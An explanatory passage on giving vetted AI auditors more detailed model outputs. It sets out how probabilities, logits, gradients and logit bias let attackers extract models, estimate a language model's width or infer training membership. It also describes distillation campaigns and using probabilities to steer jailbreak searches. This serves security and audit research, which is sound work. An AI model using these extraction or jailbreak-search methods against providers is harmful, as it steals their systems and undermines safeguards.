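# Giving vetted auditors more detailed model outputs than the public receives

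## What a model's answer can contain and why the detail is rationed

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a loan application or a typed question, and returns an answer. Most commercial models run on their owner's servers, and outsiders query them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. The owner decides what each reply contains. It may be a single word, or it may also include the model's confidence, the runner-up answers, the parts of the input that most affected the answer, or pages of working that the model wrote before answering. Output granularity is the amount of this detail.

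Some owners give different users different levels of detail. A tier is a group of users who all receive the same level. Any customer can use the public tier, which gives coarse answers, while an auditor tier gives more detailed answers to vetted people under an agreement. An auditor here is any outsider who checks a model under such an agreement or under a legal power, whether for a regulator, an evaluation organisation or a university. Owners withhold detail from everyone else mainly because they fear that someone will copy the model.

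### One query at six levels of detail

Suppose a bank's model classifies each loan application as decline, refer to a human officer, or approve. The table shows what the bank could send back about one invented applicant, next to a language model's answer to a query from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). In that worked example for developers, models classify news headlines as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. The headline in this query is about a tennis champion making a debut with a symphony orchestra.

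| Level of detail | Loan model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Decline | Art |
| Score band | Decline, 70–80% | Art, above 95% |
| Probabilities | Decline 72.3%, refer 21.8%, approve 5.9% | Art 97.23%, Sports 1.39%, and a figure for every other token |
| Logits | Decline 2.1, refer 0.9, approve −0.4 | A raw score for every token |
| Explanation | Debt ratio +1.3, missed payments +0.9, years in job −0.3, baseline +0.2 | A weight for each word of the headline |
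| Raw reasoning | None: a model of this kind writes no text | Whatever the model wrote before it settled on "Art" |

A label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. An applicant gets "decline" whether the model's probability for that outcome was 51% or 99%. The score band gives some of this information, and the full list of probabilities gives nearly all of it.

For a language model the list is very long, because the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. APIs usually return only the top few. In OpenAI's example the limit was five per position, and the run on the tennis headline was set to return two, which left 1.38% of the probability on tokens not shown. The API gives the natural logarithm of each probability, which was −0.028 for Art and −4.278 for Sports. Adding these log-probabilities across the tokens of a sentence gives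 the log-probability of the whole sentence. None of these numbers measures whether the answer is right. Elsewhere in the same example, a model assigned a probability of 99.59% to the claim that an article held enough information to answer a question, though the article only partly covered it.

Logits are the raw scores from which the probabilities come. A function known as softmax does the conversion. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

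pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where k is the number of classes and exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. For the loan applicant, exp(2.1) is 8.17, exp(0.9) is 2.46 and exp(−0.4) is 0.67. They add up to 11.30. Dividing each by that total gives 0.723, 0.218 and 0.059, the probabilities in the table.

Softmax preserves almost all the information in the logits. It loses only their absolute level, since adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The gaps between logits can still be recovered from precise probabilities. For example, the logarithm of 0.723/0.218 is 1.2, which is 2.1 minus 0.9. Rounding the probabilities loses much more information. A band of 70 to 80% shows only that the logarithm of the odds of "decline" is between 0.85 and 1.39.

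An explanation shows what drove the answer. The invented loan model adds up a weight for each feature of the application, so its explanation sums to the logit: 0.2 + 1.3 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 2.1. Neural networks do not break down so neatly, so a common substitute is the gradient, the rate at which a score would change if one input changed slightly. Both differ from asking a chatbot why it said something. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the justifications language models write on request tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

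Raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the unedited text that many current language models write before answering. The leading American companies now restrict access to it. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, includes a sample query for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The customer sees a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, a summary written by a second model. On the newest models even the summary is off by default, and no setting returns the original, although customers pay for every token of it. OpenAI's policy is much the same, according to its documentation. The API reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and can return them in encrypted form for use in later queries, but it does not return their text. Log-probabilities have become harder to get too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer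 forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a poster quoted an error message stating that they "are not supported with reasoning models", but still got some from GPT-5.1.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors and security researchers use a coarser scale to describe access. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send a model inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which it samples its next token or the activity of some of its artificial neurons. White-box access is unrestricted, so the user can see all the internal values, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and can train the model further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels.

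The colour labels are used inconsistently, and they are a poor guide to what a model's owner will consider dangerous to release. Older security papers often call access "black-box" even when the replies include confidence values, which Casper and colleagues would class as grey. Charnock and colleagues count chains of thought as something a black-box evaluator may sometimes see, because the model outputs them as text. Raw reasoning is therefore among the shallowest kinds of access on that scale, yet OpenAI and Anthropic withhold it from ordinary customers.

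### What other people can do with the detail

Model extraction means rebuilding all or part of a model from its answers to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks on commercial services in which someone without the model's parameters or training data tries to build a second model that agrees with the first on close to 100% of inputs. When the service returned precise confidence values, an attacker could copy some simple models by solving equations, but attacks that used only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, points out that an attacker who has learned a model's weights and architecture can then mount stronger attacks that require this knowledge.

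Distillation, one form of extraction, is training one model to imitate another's answers. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can also use it to copy a model's abilities without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts it attributed to one of them, DeepSeek, told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would yield training data resembling the chain of thought that Anthropic hides.

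Other accounts from 2026 also single out reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports an effort to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, and argues that this text can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. In a joint cybersecurity advisory that September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader charge against six Chinese companies and listed the extraction of chains of thought among the tactics. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that, by October, new methods had cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The companies have an obvious commercial interest in this subject, which explains why they treat the wording of a model's reasoning as something to protect.

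Membership inference instead harms people whose records were used in training. The attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data. One efficient method that NIST describes uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the true answer for that record. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them. For a classifier, the usual loss is the log-probability of the true class with the minus sign removed. If the bank did decline the invented applicant, the loss is 0.32. An attacker can get this number directly from an API that returns probabilities, though some versions of the attack work from labels. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, finding someone in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

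### The same numbers serve the auditor and the copier

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators use log-probabilities because they reduce the variance in capability test results that comes from chance in the model's sampling. They also warn that an evaluator could analyse the same log-probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture, so a developer cannot remove this risk by withholding only the sensitive numbers.

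How much auditors need the extra detail is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that outside audits miss rare failures because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that probabilities make some systematic searches for bad behaviour possible. Google argued nearly the opposite while lobbying the European Union in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as its example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and it concerns source code rather than probabilities. The risks of giving auditors more access are also unsettled. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) includes among its research questions how each form of access between black-box and white-box affects the risk of theft or duplication.

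### Structured access and the idea of tiers

One recent response is to give the detail to some people and withhold it from the rest. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers could build "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" as an alternative to either publishing a model or hiding it. People could then use the model as a tool without getting the information they would need to recreate it. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020 and never released for download.

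That chapter already contains many of the later mechanisms. Shevlane suggested tiered access for different types of users, and query quotas to limit model stealing. A query budget, the number of queries a user may make, can be set by quota, price or contract. Shevlane also raised the possibility of deeper access for approved researchers who agree not to share anything useful for reproducing the model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for a wider audience, Shevlane imagined "special logins" for researchers and asked how much of a model's inner workings a developer could expose before an attacker could steal the model.

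Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what such a login should give access to. They found that ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, although their interviewees expected this to change as models grew more capable. They recommended a research API that would provide output logits, at least to sufficiently trusted researchers on sufficiently relevant projects. Under their scheme of "differentiated access", researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements, would receive more sensitive outputs, but nobody would get more than their project required.

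Something similar was briefly available to commercial customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning to any customer. For the later Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said that the rare customers who needed the full text should contact the sales team.

Any such scheme needs a way for the owner to authenticate auditors. Before sending logits, the server receives only a query and a credential, so the owner needs some assurance that the vetted auditor is using the credential, rather than someone who has borrowed or stolen it.

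Leaks may undo the protection. Shevlane gave two reasons for distrusting selective disclosure as a means of control: the donor cannot take the information back, and the recipient can pass it on. The argument concerned code and model designs, but it applies equally to saved log-probabilities. An owner can close an auditor's account in a moment but cannot retrieve the answers already sent.

Somebody must also decide who is eligible. Bucknall and Trager suggested a board independent of the company's own research, but conceded that it would face hard questions about the criteria for each tier, what counts as research, and fairness to applicants. Shevlane had earlier acknowledged a more basic objection, that developers with a commercial interest in selling AI services may be the wrong people to choose, and proposed that a neutral third party or a government could make some of those decisions instead.

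## What each level of detail gives away about the model

Some people who try to extract a model want to copy its behaviour in a second model that gives the same answers. Others want its architecture (how many layers it has and how wide they are), its weights, or the records in its training data. Detailed answers help with all of these aims, though how much depends on the type of model. How they help is easiest to see in small models.

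### Exact probabilities can reveal a simple model completely

Logistic regression is a common model for yes-or-no decisions. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, then sums the results and a constant called the bias. The total is a logit, z, which the model turns into the probability of "yes" with the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A model with d features has d + 1 secret numbers, the d weights and the bias.

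Anyone can reverse the formula by taking the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the probability. Each exact probability therefore gives an exact total, which is a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for the whole model, where d is the number of inputs. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5, an outsider who doesn't know these values could find them with three suitable queries.

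| Features sent | Probability returned | Logit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | The bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | The first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | The second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Exact probabilities give the weights exactly. Even the four decimals in the table fix them to within 0.001.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on models they had trained on public data. A yes-or-no model took 41 queries on average to copy, and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. On Google's prediction service, the queries would have cost less than ten cents. Training a model on more data did not make it harder to copy. On Amazon's live service, the team copied a ten-class model for recognising handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

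Small neural networks were also vulnerable, although their equations are not linear and the attacker has to solve them approximately. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs. These models are very small by current standards, but the arithmetic still applies to any logistic regression.

### Rounding does little, and labels mainly raise the price

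If the API in the example rounded its answers to two decimals, it would return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The same calculation would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98, which are close enough to reproduce nearly every decision. Tramèr and colleagues found similar results on larger models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

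Decision trees were a partial exception. A tree puts each input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, and all inputs that reach the same endpoint get the same confidence value. An unusual value such as 0.83172 therefore identifies the endpoint, and an attacker can vary one feature at a time to find out which answers lead there. Rounding gives many endpoints the same value. Rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely weaken the attack on most of the classification trees in the study.

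A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input falls on. The three queries above would return yes, yes and no, and a model with weights of 1 and −1 and the same bias would return the same labels. More queries would rule out that model by locating the boundary more precisely, but they could never rule out weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1, because doubling the weights and bias doesn't change any decision. Someone who sees only labels can therefore copy all of this model's decisions without learning how confident it is in them.

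Locating the boundary takes many more queries, but in these experiments it was still affordable:

| Type of model | Average queries with probabilities | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no logistic regression | 41 | 827 for over 99% agreement; 2,050 for a more exact method |
| Logistic regression with several classes | 260 | 26,000 for over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 for about 99% agreement |

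Even the 108,200 queries would have cost about $54 at $0.50 per 1,000, Google's minimum price at the time for access to another user's model. Returning labels raised an attacker's cost roughly 20 to 100 times, which matters a great deal under a strict query budget but very little otherwise.

### Explanations can give away more than probabilities

An explanation may contain the numbers that an attacker would otherwise have to solve for. In logistic regression, the gradient of the logit is the list of weights. In the two-feature example, one such explanation returns the weights 2 and −1, and an attacker can then calculate the bias from one probability. Copying a model with 100 features would take 101 queries if each reply gave only a probability, but one query if the reply also included the gradient.

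Giving the gradient of the probability instead of the logit doesn't hide the weights. At (0, 0) that gradient is (0.47, −0.235), which is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p). The attacker knows p, so they can divide by p(1 − p) to recover the weights. The bank's explanation in the earlier loan example leaks a weight in a similar way. An applicant who sees that the debt ratio added 1.3 to the logit, and who knows the ratio the bank used, can divide 1.3 by that ratio to get its weight.

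Milli and colleagues showed that someone who can compute the gradients of a two-layer ReLU network can steal a nearly bit-for-bit equivalent, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Each internal unit in a ReLU network outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. The network's gradient stays constant until an input crosses one of these thresholds, then jumps by an amount proportional to the weights of the unit that has just switched on.

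Withholding gradients protects the model only partly, because an attacker can estimate them from ordinary outputs. Raising the first feature in the example from 0 to 0.01 raises the probability from 0.62246 to 0.62715, which gives a slope of about 0.47. This method takes one extra query per feature and needs precise outputs. Rounded to two decimals, the two probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.63, which give a slope of 1. Rounding is therefore much more effective against this method than against solving equations from widely spaced queries.

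Attacks of this kind do not scale to commercial language models. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons: the models take tokens as inputs, which an attacker cannot adjust by small amounts such as 0.01; they contain components that the attacks cannot handle; they are orders of magnitude larger; and their APIs return numbers of limited precision. However, a different weakness, in the last step of the calculation, made it possible to extract part of a language model.

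### Why a language model's scores expose its width

Just before producing a token, a language model condenses what it has computed about the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The last layer is a table of weights, W, that turns the hidden state h into one logit per token in the vocabulary: logits = W × h. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Carlini and colleagues give GPT-4's vocabulary as about 100,000 tokens, while the models in Meta's LLaMA family had 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

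A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens shows why this matters. If the hidden state is (a, b), suppose the four logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts might produce these replies:

| Hidden state (secret) | Logits returned |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4, 2 |

The third reply equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, so it adds nothing new, and every later reply will also be a mixture of those two. Each reply has four numbers, but all the replies lie on a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. The rank of the collection is the largest number of replies that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. An outsider who sees the rank stop rising at two has learned the model's width without seeing a hidden state.

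The same thing happens at full scale. Carlini and colleagues collected logits from Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, and found that the rank stopped rising after slightly more than 2,048 prompts. Rounding errors make real replies slightly imperfect mixtures, so the team estimated the width by finding where additional directions in the data suddenly became tiny. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, then established that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

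Probabilities work as well as logits for this purpose, since softmax removes only the logits' absolute level. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved that the probabilities are confined in the same way. They made the discovery independently at about the same time.

The replies also reveal most of the information in W, but not its exact weights, because doubling every hidden state and halving every weight in W would leave all the logits unchanged, and many other pairs of changes also cancel out. Apart from this ambiguity, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models almost perfectly, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed the widths.

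| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of the last two models, but Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of 4,096 for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They said the estimate cost less than $1,000 to produce. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but preferred 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two and any faulty replies would have pushed the measurement up. They also guessed, based on other models of that width, that the model used around 7 billion parameters at a time. This guess is the weakest step, because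 they acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its parameters for each token.

The last layer is a small part of a language model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it is a table of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it and no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Finlayson and colleagues added that knowing the model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues still considered the attack significant because nobody had previously stolen any precise information about a deployed transformer, the type of network behind these models.

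### Which features the providers withdrew

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens. Customers could also use a setting called logit bias to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a particular word. An attacker could use a large bias to push any token into the top five, read its log-probability and then correct for the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary produced the complete list.

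Logit bias lets users change what the model does without adding detail to its answers, yet users could combine it with five log-probabilities to recover 100,000 of them. Anyone designing a tier therefore has to consider which settings its users can change as well as which numbers they see. Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as unlimited control over sampling randomness, might also leak logits.

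The two teams disagreed somewhat about what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues, who had told the affected companies before publishing, listed several defences. Providers could remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or prohibit its use in the same query as log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They could also pad the last layer with meaningless extra dimensions to make the model appear wider than it was, or add noise to the logits. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for providers to change their practices. They thought the leak did more good than harm, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

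They also explained why removing log-probabilities alone is not enough. If logit bias is still available, an attacker can increase a token's bias until the model switches to that token, and the size of the bias then shows how far the token's score was below the top score. They estimated that mapping the subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo this way would cost about $16,400, compared with about $500 using the top five log-probabilities. Anyone who has the map can reconstruct all 100,000 scores for a new prompt from about 800 calls instead of 25,000, and can pass the map on to others. Removing logit bias would be effective, because they knew of no method that recovered full outputs without it.

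Providers seem to have gone further than either team asked. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial APIs now reveal the log-probability of only the token the model produced and no longer accept logit biases. Some of OpenAI's newer reasoning models do not provide even that log-probability, as the error message on the company's developer forum showed.

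### What a single log-probability still reveals

Ellis and colleagues then asked what an attacker could learn under these restrictions. Their method, NightVision, uses prompts for which the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. The attacker requests the next token many times and records the one log-probability that comes with each reply. Once the same few thousand tokens have appeared after each of thousands of prompts, their log-probabilities form a table whose rank again reflects the model's width.

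The work is slow because the attacker cannot choose which token to see. Even if a model had 100,000 equally likely tokens, seeing half of them after one prompt would take about 69,000 requests. The experiments used up to a million requests per prompt.

NightVision estimates a model's depth, or number of layers, by timing how long the model takes to produce its first token. The model must process the whole prompt first, and for long prompts this takes time roughly proportional to the depth times the width times the square of the prompt's length. An attacker who has estimated the width can compare the timings with those of open models to solve for the depth, and then estimate the number of parameters. The timing stage needs about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the total.

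Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The average error in the width was 23%. The estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. On the larger models, the average errors were about 40% for the width, 25% for the depth and 65% for the number of parameters. These estimates are fairly rough, since a 40% error could turn a width of 4,096 into about 2,460 or 5,730. They did not test a commercial API, where varying hardware and traffic would probably make the timings less reliable.

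It is also expensive. A typical target required around 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier attack would have needed. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that comes to $400,000, for a worse estimate than Carlini and colleagues obtained from OpenAI's models for at most $800. The restrictions have not completely hidden width, but they have made it much more expensive to estimate.

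### Plain text still carries probabilities

Even if an API returns only text, users can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often that answer appears, as long as the model chooses its words at random. If the answer has probability p, the standard error of the estimate after n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, a standard error of 0.01 requires 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 samples.

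Two and a half thousand short queries cost very little, so withholding a probability of this size hardly prevents anyone from estimating it. Sampling takes far more queries when the estimate must be very precise or the answer is rare. For a probability near 0.5, matching the precision of one log-probability given to four decimals would take about 400 million samples. Measuring an answer that the model gives once in a thousand times, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, would take about 100,000. Sampling also works only if the model's answers vary. The bank's loan model would return "decline" for the same application every time, so repeating the query would add no information.

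Text alone can give a hint of a model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe work by Li (2026) that tests models on obscure facts, which a model can supply only if it has memorised them. Larger models can memorise more of these facts, so comparing a model with open models of known size gives an estimate of its parameter count. The test needs only the model's answers, so reducing the detail of outputs would not stop it.

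### Copying behaviour from answers and reasoning

Distillation doesn't require these hidden numbers, because the copier trains their own model (the student) directly on the original model's answers. Full probabilities can make each example more informative, because they also show how likely the original model was to give other answers. Raw reasoning adds the intermediate steps.

Anthropic's sample query asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The bare answer is 21. The working shows that subtracting 462 twice from 1071 leaves 147, that subtracting 147 three times from 462 leaves 21, and that 21 divides 147. A student can learn a procedure from the working and apply it to other numbers.

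Providers have become less willing to show their models' reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Google's Gemini models showed users their reasoning but quickly stopped, probably because Google feared distillation. It adds that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini. Anthropic's change seems to have been more gradual. A commenter in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* noted that, according to Anthropic's documents for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company usually showed the full reasoning and summarised only the longest examples. The documents for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 omitted that statement.

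The developer Simon Willison describes a paper in which researchers recovered the hidden, unedited reasoning of several companies' production models. The companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks later stopped working. Others seeking to copy models have tried to rebuild the reasoning from the outputs they could see. In its February 2026 account of three Chinese laboratories, Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had moved on to a more targeted effort to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

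The reported query counts have grown quickly. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and it redirected its campaign within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model. OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter in which Anthropic next accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Alibaba's figure was 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added. The larger campaign targeted Claude's reasoning transcripts, long after Anthropic had begun to replace some of them with summaries.

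A limit on each customer's queries would have done little to stop the campaign. On its busiest day it produced nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is fewer than 860 per account, which a business running automated software could plausibly reach. Some copiers don't need to send queries at all. The Hacker News reports that laboratories bought transcripts from proxy service operators, who had saved their customers' conversations with American models without asking. In other cases, according to Anthropic, laboratories secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies.

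These figures all come from Anthropic, and they measure the effort put into distillation better than its success. Interconnects treats how much Chinese laboratories actually benefit from distillation as the core question. NSA, CISA and FBI have no doubt that the benefit is large, and call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. They say that Moonshot, for example, extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's newest models return at most a summary of their reasoning, so if the agencies are right, hiding the full reasoning did not make a recent model useless to copiers. But this does not show how much more Moonshot would have gained from the full text.

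The agencies mostly recommend detecting suspicious accounts and sharing information about them. They also advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly, so that the data is less useful. The same advisory reports that copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would probably have no such checks, and would get worse answers.

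### How much protection each target gets

Coarser answers protect the last layer of a language model best. Neither team that discovered the leak published a way to extract this layer without logit bias, and NightVision estimates the layer's width without recovering its weights. Coarser answers protect the architecture mostly by increasing the number of requests needed to infer it. A rough NightVision estimate would take around ten billion requests, more than 60 times as many as the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported. Timing and memorised facts still give clues to a model's size with less effort, however few numbers the API returns.

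Training data is harder to generalise about. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a kernel logistic regression, a less common model that makes predictions by comparing each input with stored training examples. Solving its equations gave them recognisable copies of handwritten digits from the training set. They also extracted a face-recognition model with about 41,000 queries and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training data. Doing this directly through the API would have taken about 800,000 queries. Both attacks used returned probabilities, so withholding these would have made them harder.

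Coarsening the outputs still protects people's records only indirectly. Differential privacy protects them directly by limiting how much any one record can influence the model during training. It doesn't protect the owner's other secrets. Tramèr and colleagues observed that a model ignoring its training data, with every weight set to zero, would be perfectly private, but an outsider could still work out its weights.

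Limiting output detail protects a model's behaviour least, because the answers are what the provider sells. A classifier's owner can make copying perhaps 100 times more expensive by returning only labels, but someone with a stolen auditor credential could still copy the model at the lower cost. A language model's owner can do less to prevent copying. It can withhold log-probabilities and reasoning, but every paying customer still receives text good enough to train on.

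## What auditors can establish with richer outputs

Coarse answers make a model harder to audit as well as harder to copy, and they make some audit findings impossible. Casper and colleagues made the fullest case for giving auditors more access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on guessing which ones matter. The auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

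The same paper lists the techniques that each kind of access makes possible:

| What the auditor can do | Techniques this adds |
|---|---|
| Send queries and read answers | Test questions, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, attacks developed on an open model |
| See probabilities | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| See gradients, weights and internal activity | Attacks computed from gradients, attacks on internal values, study of the model's mechanisms |
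| Train the model further | Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |

An output tier can supply probabilities, and perhaps gradients as a form of explanation, but not the weights or the ability to change them. The paper appeared before companies began selling models that write long hidden reasoning, so its list has no row for raw reasoning, which is an important omission.

Auditors can use a model's output probabilities to guide an attack, because the probabilities can show progress before the text changes. Suppose an auditor is looking for a wording that makes a model begin a harmful reply with "Sure", and one change raises the probability of that word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model almost certainly refuses both times, so an auditor who sees only the text can't tell that the change helped. An auditor who sees the probabilities can keep the change and build on it.

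### Rare answers in one query

An auditor may want to know how likely a model is to give one particular answer that it almost never gives. If the probability p is 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer even once. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes far more:

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.1²) = 0.9999 / 0.000001 ≈ 1,000,000

If the API returns the answer's log-probability, the auditor needs one query. The reply is −9.21, and exp(−9.21) is 0.0001.

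This works only if the API will score an answer that the auditor supplies. A list of the top five tokens would usually omit a token this rare, and an API that reports only the token the model produced would show it about once in 10,000 tries. A longer answer can be rare even if none of its individual tokens are rare. For example, ten tokens that each have a probability of 40% make a string with a probability of about 1 in 9,500.

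The method measures the probability of a specified string, but most audit questions concern a class of behaviour, such as threatening the user, and a model could word a threat in countless ways. If an auditor scores 50 different threats and each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, the total of 1 in 200,000 is only a lower bound on the probability of any threat. The model might still threaten one user in a thousand in words the auditor never thought of. Sampling is better suited to such questions because a person or another model can judge whether each reply is a threat.

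Models that reason before answering cause a further problem, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought almost always lead to a particular answer and the other half never do. A single query would return a probability near 1 or near 0, when the overall probability is about one half. The auditor would have to sample many chains and average the results, so seeing probabilities would save far fewer queries.

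### Less noise in benchmark scores

Charnock and colleagues cite Miller (2024) for the related point that log-probabilities allow more accurate estimates of a model's performance than sampling alone. Take a multiple-choice test with N questions, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. If it answers each question once, the variance of its score is

(variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

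The variance of pᵢ, the model's probability of answering question i correctly, reflects the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier or harder. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects chance in sampling the model's answers. An auditor who can see the probabilities can remove this second source of variance by averaging them directly instead of marking each sampled answer right or wrong.

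For example, suppose a test has 400 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 50% chance in the other. Its expected score is 70%. If the auditor sees only one answer per question, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. If the auditor sees the model's probability of answering each question correctly, it is 1.0. But an auditor without those probabilities could reduce it to 1.2 by asking every question ten times, which costs little for short questions.

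The technique suits tests with one-token answers, but evaluators of the most capable models now rely heavily on much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2025 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks, and log-probabilities do not reduce that part. METR's (2026) list of what OpenAI provided for its June assessment of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, included raw reasoning but no log-probabilities.

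### Scores and explanations from a classifier

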